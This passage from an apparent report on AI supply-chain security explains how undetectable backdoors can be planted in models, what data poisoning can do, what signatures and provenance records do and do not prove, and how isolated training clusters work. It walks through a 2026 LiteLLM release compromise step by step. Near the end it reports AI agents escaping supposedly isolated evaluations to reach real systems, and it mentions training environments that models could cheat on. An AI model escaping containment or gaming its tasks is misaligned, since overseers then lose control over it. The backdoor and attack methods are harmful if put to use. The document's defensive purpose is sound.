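All of these methods miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no method can catch every backdoor if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some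 fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

One theorem covers inspectors who can submit applications and see the decisions but can't look inside the model. The company can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without the key. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the decision. An inspector without the key can't find even one application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree.

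This theorem assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). However, the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

A stronger theorem covers inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that makes its decisions with the formula

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

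Here x is the application. The company draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random before training, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest company draws the random numbers with a secret pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and a rejection becomes an approval.

To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard to solve in practice, and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company tampers only with the random numbers, so it can use the bank's own data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly.

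The proof shows that undetectable backdoors are possible, so no general test can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. It doesn't rule out detecting other backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the simple ones in its test.

The stronger theorem also applies only to certain networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a modern language model. Developers normally adjust all of a network's weights during training, including those that start out random. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values could survive that training.

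The attacker also needs to control the training, or at least its random numbers, and someone who plants poisoned pages on the web controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them. One of the methods they had in mind, spectral signatures, later failed as a filter against the Phantom Transfer data, so their suggestion is less reassuring than it was in 2022. That failure is still much weaker evidence against detection than a proof that every method must fail.

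The bank may also be able to stop a backdoor from working without finding it. It can make several copies of an application, add small random changes to each, run the classifier on them and average the results. This cancels the effect of the attacker's change if that change is much smaller than the random ones. An attacker who knows the size of the random changes can make a larger one, and random changes that are too large make the classifier less accurate for honest applicants.

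Finally, the theorem is about inspecting a finished model, and the bank could check the training instead. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only if the bank can specify the procedure in advance, which is difficult when it hired the company for its expertise.

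## Signatures and provenance records

Inspecting a finished model can't rule out every backdoor, so developers also look for evidence of who made it and how. Signatures and provenance records are good evidence that a file came from a particular supplier, but much weaker evidence that the supplier made it properly. For example, in October 2026 LiteLLM's own release pipeline signed and published an attacker's malware.

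### How a signature works

A supplier that wants to sign files first generates a linked pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a file m, a program computes the file's hash, H(m), and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, s. Anyone with the public key can then check the result:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

Verify(public key, H(m), s) = accept or reject

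If anyone changes the file, its hash changes and the check fails. Nobody without the private key can, in practice, produce a signature that passes.

A hash alone gives less protection than a signature. If a supplier posts a model and its hash on the same website, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too, but can't sign the replacement without the supplier's private key.

Users still need to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. To help with this, an organisation they already trust can sign a certificate that names the supplier as the key's holder. The supplier has to guard the private key for as long as the key is in use. A thief who copies it can sign anything in the supplier's name, and users can't tell from a signature alone when it was made.

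### Short-lived keys and public logs

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-term storage of private keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

1. The signing program proves its identity, for example with a token that GitHub issues to one particular build pipeline.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
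3. The program signs the model.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the supplier publishes proof of the log entry alongside the model.

A user can check all this long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

A log of signatures or provenance records has to be hard to rewrite unnoticed. A common design is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing an old entry changes the final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that hash can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in the log takes only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the final hash, about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

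Sigstore presents the log as a way to monitor signing, so that a rogue insider can't release a model as if the company had signed it. The log only stops the insider from doing so in secret. Somebody at the company still has to watch the log and recognise that a release is unauthorised, which is difficult if the insider uses the official pipeline and the entry looks like all the others.

### Attestations and the SLSA levels

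An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or checked a component. It might identify the pipeline that built a package and the source code it used. The in-toto framework gives these statements a common format, in which each one identifies a file by its hash and contains a claim about it. Sigstore puts the statement and its signature in an envelope, then puts the envelope in a bundle with the certificate or public key needed to check the signature (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025).

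The in-toto framework can also connect several steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. If a team tests one file and then packages a different one, the hashes don't match and the check fails.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust a build record. It has four build levels.

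| Level | What the supplier provides | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how it built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service produces and signs | Changing the package or the record after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering from another build, or forging the record during the build |

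The build levels don't cover the quality of the source code. If a maintainer adds malware to the source, a Level 3 build service will still package it and sign an accurate record of the build. Users also have to check the record against what they expect, which requires knowing which repository the package should come from.

### Who signs models

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An attacker could replace the configuration or tokenizer, for example, without changing the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that covers all the files. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program lists every file with its hash and signs the list. It stores the signature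 in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. Suppliers can sign with Sigstore, certificates from their own organisation, or plain keys.

NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, said that Google's model hub, Kaggle, was also adopting it.

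A signature protects only users who check it. NVIDIA's software for running models compares downloaded files with expected hashes automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate procedure, in which the user finds the exact version of the model, downloads its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs another program. Under these instructions, the certificate comes from the same catalogue service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

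Readers can also easily mistake whose signature a model carries. The catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1, signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's release. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so if someone altered a model earlier, for example in storage, NVIDIA would sign the altered version.

### The cost of signing very large files

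Computing a model's hash requires reading every byte of the model. Gan and Ghodsi report that this took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, the model is 6.4 gigabytes, so hashing took up to about four seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven minutes and a one-terabyte model more than an hour. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise estimate several minutes for 100 gigabytes on an ordinary processor.

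This matters little to a developer who signs a model once, after weeks of training, but more to a company that wants to check a model every time it loads one. Gan and Ghodsi recommend such frequent checks because insiders can tamper with stored models. They mention an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Fine-tuning or compressing a model also produces a new file that needs its own signature, and Spoczynski and Melara say a company may have to check dozens of versions a day.

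Both teams speed up the work by moving it to graphics processors, where the model has to be loaded anyway. Standard hashing processes a file in sequence, but a Merkle tree lets thousands of small processors hash separate blocks at the same time. Gan and Ghodsi's system was up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. It can also give each layer of a model its own hash, so if a developer fine-tunes only the last few layers, the hashes show that the others are unchanged.

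Checking a file on the graphics processor also closes a small security gap. If one program checks the file and another loads it later, an attacker can replace it in between.

### From "signed" to "safe"

People often treat a signed component as a safe one. That conclusion rests on four assumptions, and a signature supports only some of them.

| Assumption | What a valid signature contributes | What could still be wrong |
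|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Strong evidence that nobody has changed it since signing | Someone changed it before signing |
| The key belongs to the named supplier | Evidence only if the user has a reliable way to link the key to the supplier | A thief has the key, or the user accepted the wrong identity |
| The supplier's pipeline used only approved source | Nothing, unless a trustworthy build record comes with it | Someone altered the pipeline or gave it different source |
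| The approved source is harmless | Nothing | The source contains a flaw, sabotage or poisoned data |

A model's "source" includes its training data and any earlier model it started from. A company can choose a dataset carefully, train on it in a secure pipeline, sign the resulting model, and still distribute a backdoor that was in the dataset.

The link between a key and a supplier can fail even when nobody steals the key. Trusted Publishing lets a package registry accept releases from a project's build pipeline without a stored password. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, identified the pipeline by its repository's name when it should have used the repository's permanent ID. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the company Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed to this flaw. Adebayo does not report any attacks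 on those packages. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

Users can make a similar mistake when they check a signature. Software often lets them specify a pattern for the signer's identity, and a pattern that is too loose may accept any pipeline in a company's account, including a poorly guarded experimental one. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* therefore tells users to require the exact identity of its release pipeline.

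### The LiteLLM compromise of 21 October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted several of the defences described above. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated environments for tests, a separate repository for releases, Trusted Publishing on PyPI, and signatures on the company's Docker images. Seven months later, attackers published malware through this improved pipeline.

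*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the agent tool. The tool needed access to GitHub so that its agents could propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of every repository. It also bypassed two-factor authentication, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed that check.

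The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's build pipelines to steal more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Next, the attacker proposed a change to the release repository that would make it build LiteLLM from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the necessary approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change directly.

Normally, an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, the company was publishing more often than usual and had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release another had started. The attacker started a release with the first engineer's stolen token and approved it with the second's.

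LiteLLM acknowledges on its incident page that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The release went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed the problem shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release.

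A user who checked the signature on one of the malicious Docker images would have correctly confirmed that the signature was LiteLLM's and that the image had not changed since LiteLLM's pipeline signed it. The attack worked because the pipeline had used source code that nobody at LiteLLM had approved.

The approved source appears to have been clean. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the PyPI release with LiteLLM's public repository and found that no public commit contained the malicious additions. The release also didn't match its version tag, which pointed to code labelled 1.108.0.

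Comparing the package with the public source would therefore have exposed the attack, as it would have in March. But the comparison needs some judgement, because an automatic rule that rejected every difference would also have rejected genuine LiteLLM releases. Five files in the release differed from the closest public version, and four of those differences were harmless edits that also appear in genuine releases.

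A SLSA build record might have helped, depending on its detail. A record that named only the pipeline would not have helped, because the release came from the right pipeline. If the record had also listed the repository the pipeline took its code from, a user who accepted only builds from the usual repository could have rejected the release.

### Whether the approval device would have stopped the attack

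Jensen and Wang say that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the device requirement anyway. This is plausible, since the attacker had already used the same token to remove other restrictions. They believe the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in GitHub's logs. However, one more entry probably would not have alerted LiteLLM in time. The attacker had already done something conspicuous by disabling the restrictions on the release repository, and LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malware was public.

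On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to its later report, which the company treats as authoritative, one account could switch off several of these controls, so they look much less independent.

A stronger arrangement would keep a signing key on the device and have users require a signature from that key. The owner of the GitHub organisation could still change the approval rule but could not produce the signature. This would help only if the person holding the device checked what they were signing.

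LiteLLM instead replaced its signing key on 23 October and has used Sigstore's short-lived certificates since 15 November, so it no longer stores a signing key that an attacker could steal. However, the certificate identifies the company's release pipeline, which the attacker took over, so a repeat of the October attack would probably also produce a valid certificate.

LiteLLM tells users to trust signatures from its old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. A user who finds an image signed with that key needs reliable evidence of when it appeared, which a public log can provide.

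### Why a hash doesn't show how a model was made

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that independent parties can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, and get identical files. Nobody can check ordinary model training this way, because repeating a run produces different weights even when no one has tampered with it.

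If an intruder plants a backdoor during training, the developer's systems may still sign the weights and an accurate-looking record of the run. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto therefore only shift users' trust from the file to whoever signed the record and the machines that produced it. The record also has to be right the first time, because a developer can't recreate lost training records the way a software company can rebuild a package after losing its build log.

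Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work of producing a model into steps that give the same result every time and steps that don't. For Olmo 3, an outsider could in principle repeat a step such as removing duplicate documents or converting a file, and compare hashes. Signed records would then have to cover only the training itself. This would leave an attacker fewer steps to tamper with undetected, although someone could still add a backdoor to the weights during training.

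Models also tend to derive from many other models. The Allen Institute averaged two fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, both trained on answers from other companies' models. A full history would need records for all of those models, the data behind them, and any models that helped make that data. An attestation can list any number of inputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to go too far when they say that existing frameworks can't represent such a history. The greater difficulty is that the records belong to different organisations, and a developer can't include a record that its supplier never made or won't share.

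### Compressed models

Many people run a compressed, or quantized, version of a model instead of the weights the developer signed. Often a third party makes this version, and the developer's signature doesn't match it.

The person who compressed the model can sign the new files, but the signature shows only who published them. Someone who added a backdoor during compression could also sign the result. To verify that the compressed files came from the original model, a user would have to compress the original again in the same way and get an identical file.

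Liu and Tsai tested how often an outsider could repeat the compression used to make files in the GGUF format. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. None had enough information to repeat the compression with confidence.

The result is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the computer and compiler that produced a file. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the repositories, but the publishers of only 19 stated which version of llama.cpp, the usual compression program, they had used.

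The computer matters because of rounding. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once at the end. The compression program uses many such calculations to choose a scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny rounding difference can change the scale and therefore the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in a common four-bit format. They reproduced seven of the eight files on one common type of processor, and five on another, after adding two missing details: the compiler's rounding setting and, for some models, the exact treatment of each part of the model. Most of these files were therefore reproducible, but their publishers had left out details needed to reproduce them.

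The remedy looks fairly easy to adopt. One compiler setting, which is not llama.cpp's default, produced identical files on all the machines tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse. Publishers would also have to supply their calibration data (statistics about the weights, used to guide the compression), because Liu and Tsai could not recreate these exactly.

Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one is much less secure than requiring an exact match. In Liu and Tsai's tests, ordinary differences between machines could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change.

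An exact match proves that someone compressed the stated original in the stated way. The original may still be malicious. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until an honest user compresses it, and the user's copy would then match exactly and contain the same harmful behaviour.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Spoczynski and Melara say there is still no efficient way to tie records about training data to the resulting model. A developer can sign both a dataset and a model, but the signatures don't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset alone.

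*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to test such a claim. The developer gives a checker the training data, the code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and sees whether the resulting weights are close to the ones the developer reported. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so it can't choose convenient ones afterwards.

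Another of their tests uses the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. The checker can measure how well the saved copies predict each part of the declared data. If the improvement doesn't appear when it should, the developer may not have used that data.

These tests suit a regulator who wants to know roughly what a model was trained on, but they are less suited to finding a backdoor. The memory test can show that the training data included the declared documents, but not that it included no others. Repeated training only has to come close to the reported weights, so a small amount of undeclared data might go unnoticed. For the simple backdoor described earlier, 250 documents were enough. The checker also needs access to the data and weights, which most companies guard closely.

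Exact repetition would make a stricter test possible. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated training exactly for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They did the training calculations with extra digits of precision, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded how the computer had rounded borderline cases. An auditor with a different type of graphics processor could then follow the same rounding decisions and get identical weights. Their largest model, a version of GPT-2, had 117 million weights, whereas the largest Olmo 3 model has more than 270 times as many. Repeating all of Olmo 3's pretraining would also take an auditor 47 days on about a thousand processors.

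Special hardware could avoid the repetition. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program ran on which inputs. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this approach promising but say it isn't yet available at the scale of the largest training runs. Users would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

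## Isolated development environments

A component can carry a valid signature and still be malicious, as LiteLLM's October release was. Isolation limits the damage by restricting which files such a component can read and which other computers it can contact.

### Degrees of isolation

Developers can isolate a single program, a build, a cluster of machines or a whole network.

A sandboxed process is a program running on an ordinary machine under restrictions that the operating system enforces. Sandboxes are useful for everyday work and for testing unfamiliar components. If each program can read only the files it needs, a malicious package in one sandbox can't steal the passwords in another. This protection fails if the sandbox software has a flaw, or if somebody puts a valuable password inside the sandbox for convenience.

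To build software without network access, a build pipeline first downloads a fixed list of components and checks their hashes, then disconnects from the network before running any of their code. This stops a malicious setup script from downloading more malware or sending stolen passwords to an attacker. The script can still tamper with the software being built, which may later run on a connected machine.

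Training takes many machines that constantly exchange data, so developers usually isolate the cluster as a whole. They block its outbound traffic by default and allow only a short list of destinations, such as the internal mirror and a storage service. On a cluster like this, the LiteLLM malware could have collected passwords but could not have sent them directly to the attackers' servers. Malware could still send data out through any permitted destination, especially one where outsiders can also open accounts.

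The strictest form is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. An attacker can't control its machines over the internet, but people still have to carry files in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites press reports about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant. According to those reports, the attackers first compromised five of the plant's suppliers and then had a mechanic bring the malware in on a USB device.

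### Credentials, accounts and protected processors

Isolation works better when the programs inside the environment hold few useful secrets. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a thief has little time to use it. Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the environment and can use the credential immediately, or who can keep requesting new ones.

Developers can also use separate accounts for building and releasing software. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing token in a separate release account, the malicious scanner in its build pipeline could not have stolen it in March.

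This separation has to hold against people with administrative powers, and LiteLLM's failed to do so in October, after staff had relaxed an approval step. RAND says it is critical that nobody can bypass a rule requiring two people to approve sensitive code. For the most sensitive changes, it also suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight, before anyone else sees it.

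Confidential computing runs approved programs in a protected area of the processor that other software, including the operating system, can't read. A developer can check the processor's signed statement of which program is running before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Malware that controls the rest of the machine, or a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, would then see only encrypted weights. This doesn't protect against malware in the approved program or poisoned training data.

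The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although it was not yet ready for routine use on AI processors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes remaining gaps in the technology. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depend on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers don't claim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also be able to leak data by combining approved operations that are individually harmless.

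### The controlled entry point

However isolated a cluster is, developers have to bring in training data, packages, pretrained models and security updates. They can send all of it through one controlled entry point and apply the checks on components and data sources there. Anything harmful that passes those checks enters the cluster.

Thiergart and colleagues describe an entry point for outside data that works in four steps:

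1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automated detectors examine it for poisoning and for content designed to manipulate AI models.
3. Data that passes moves inside. Data that fails, or that the detectors can't process, goes into quarantine for people to review.
4. The developer records which version of the detectors examined each item, so that it can screen old data again when the detectors improve.

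The detectors are the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available ones are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that making them sufficient will take research breakthroughs. If the detectors include language models, an attacker can also write material to mislead them.

Human reviewers may never see a poisoned document that the automated detectors miss. The standard's overview says that outside data stays in staging until it has been through both automated detection and human review, but the detailed requirements send reviewers only the data that the detectors have quarantined, and allow them to review a sample of it.

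Screening can also fall behind without an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, faster than it could vet them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat on. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed earlier warnings as false alarms. These faults were accidental, and deliberately hidden ones would presumably be harder to catch.

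### Two contaminated inputs in one cluster

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster that can't connect to the internet, and two contaminated inputs pass the checks at the entry point. One is a new release of a familiar package, which now steals credentials. The other is a large web dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents, as many as Souly and colleagues used to plant a simple backdoor in their experiments.

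When a training program imports the package, the package's malicious code collects the passwords and keys that the program can read and tries to send them to the attacker's server. The firewall blocks the connection and records the attempt. If somebody notices the record, the team can remove the package and replace the passwords and keys.

The team also has to check for tampering, because the malware ran with the training program's permissions. If that program could write to the stored data or weights, the malware could have changed them without any outside connection. The team can compare the data with hashes recorded before the package arrived, as long as the malware couldn't reach the hashes. Weights change throughout training, so the team may have to restart training from a copy saved before the package arrived.

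The training program reads the poisoned documents along with the rest of the dataset, and the model learns the backdoor as it would have on a connected machine. The documents don't make any network connections, so the firewall has nothing to block, and the logs look like those of an ordinary training run. The backdoor is still in the model when the developer releases it.

Isolation is most effective against theft, remote control by an outsider, and the spread of malware to other systems. It also gives some protection against sabotage, because malware can alter only the files it can reach and outsiders can't as easily poison data already inside the environment. It does not protect against data that was poisoned before it was brought in, or against a backdoor in a pretrained model.

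### RAND's security levels

Developers often describe their model security in terms of five levels that RAND proposed in 2024 after interviewing 31 experts. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table gives examples of RAND's measures for supply chains and isolation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Supply chain | Isolation |
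|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software | An ordinary firewall |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Review suppliers' security | Weights only on servers, and a separate network for guests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Track all installed software, and require suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the developer | Access to weights only through restricted programs, with a cap on output, or on an isolated network |
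| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run only approved programs, all built to SLSA Level 3 | Weights in physically separate systems, with hardware that limits output |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Build software internally or get it from an extremely reliable source | Weights on a completely isolated network or in special tamper-resistant devices |

RAND said in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet achievable. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

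RAND designed the levels to prevent the theft of weights, and says that protecting the wider system from tampering is not its focus. A level is therefore limited evidence of a developer's supply-chain security. For example, RAND suggests that the data leaving a Level 4 system in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing all of it would take 20 years. RAND advises leaving a large safety margin, because a compressed or partial copy could still be useful.

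The same cap allows nearly 1,600 bytes per second. A password or access key is much shorter than that, so an attacker could send one out in a fraction of a second. To stop that kind of theft, the developer also has to restrict where data can go.

RAND is also cautious about the SLSA requirement at Level 4, calling it a benefit but "far from a guarantee". A program can meet SLSA Level 3 while depending on packages that don't, so the developer has to check every dependency separately.

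### Later work on the highest level

In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach RAND's top security level. The attack routes it lists include deliberately compromising the machine-learning supply chain and gaining digital access to air-gapped networks. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, said the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states.

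The standard by Thiergart and colleagues, released as a preliminary draft in March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to prepare. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that involves security engineers from leading AI laboratories in its technical work. The group wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts research, training and internal use of the model on an air-gapped network. This network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where programs can access the most sensitive weights directly. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively there. Researchers and AI agents can try out less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network, so a malicious package in one of those environments would have no direct access to the most sensitive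 weights.

Unlike RAND's 2024 levels, the draft aims to prevent tampering as well as theft, and treats poisoned training data as a form of malicious code. It asks developers to keep an inventory of their suppliers, assess them continuously, and make them pass the security requirements on to their own subcontractors. It requires encrypted links between sites to use encryption devices from two different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's device doesn't expose the traffic.

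Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting one in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities that only run trained models. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND says developers could build these facilities today with proven technology, but the fixed software, limited connections and restricted access make them unsuitable for general use. Those limits would be even harder to accept in research, where people constantly change the code and data.

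Isolation also can't fully contain knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that valuable training methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Methods also leave the isolated network when a developer explains them to a data contractor such as Mercor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation reached Hugging Face's production systems, as described in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

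OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists the company's new controls. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for work that runs untrusted code, including code written by its models, and for software that attackers could compromise through a model's output. It has separated riskier work from the internet so that compromising one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that people and programs hold permanently.

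Anthropic began a similar effort in April. It says that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It has also tightened the isolated environments where it runs its work.

Both companies adopted these controls partly to contain their own models, but many of them would also limit a malicious package. A cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default would stop either a model or a package from contacting an unapproved server. The companies describe the controls themselves, in too little detail for outsiders to judge how strict they are. Neither company explains in these documents how it checks the outside packages and datasets that enter its clusters, so the documents are of little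 use for assessing the risk from poisoned data.

Isolation also has to exist in practice. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly, leaving it connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. At Level 4, RAND recommends testing the isolation continuously, using harmless software inside the protected system that keeps trying to contact the outside world. If the software succeeds, the team knows there is a gap.

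Neither company claims to have moved its research onto an air-gapped network. Anthropic said in the May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It still planned to finish the first phase of its research into the idea, but postponed the deadline from May to the end of September to work on broader security improvements first.

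### Costs and exceptions

The most obvious drawback is slower research. OpenAI says its new requirements brought "great cost and delays". It stopped some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in mid-August many tasks were still waiting to move to the new environments. Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Both companies were making other changes at the same time, so these figures overstate the effect of isolation alone.

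Strict isolation can also rule out common development practices. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights. Its Level 3 allows that access only on an isolated network. The Level 5 draft may make training across several sites impossible because it bars direct network connections between weight enclaves at different sites. Any transfer above the output limit therefore has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates this way once a day, whereas ordinary training exchanges them constantly.

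Security updates take longer too, because they must also pass through the entry point. RAND's Level 3 allows seven days to install a critical update on production systems. A seven-day wait for new releases would use up all of that time, which is another reason to exempt urgent fixes. Isolation makes some delays less dangerous, since an outsider can't directly reach a flawed machine on an air-gapped network, but malware already inside can still exploit the flaw.

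An isolated network also needs its own copies of services that the rest of the company already has, such as package mirrors, code storage and login systems. Each copy costs money and needs updates, and a neglected copy can become a security weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a separate network for managing AI hardware, with its own logins and records.

These costs create pressure to make exceptions, especially when something breaks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing a break-in. At an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour, a one-day shutdown would cost about $49,000 for the 1,024 processors that trained Olmo 3 and $4.8 million for a cluster of 100,000. A manager may be tempted to avoid that cost by reconnecting a machine before anyone knows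 whether it is still compromised.

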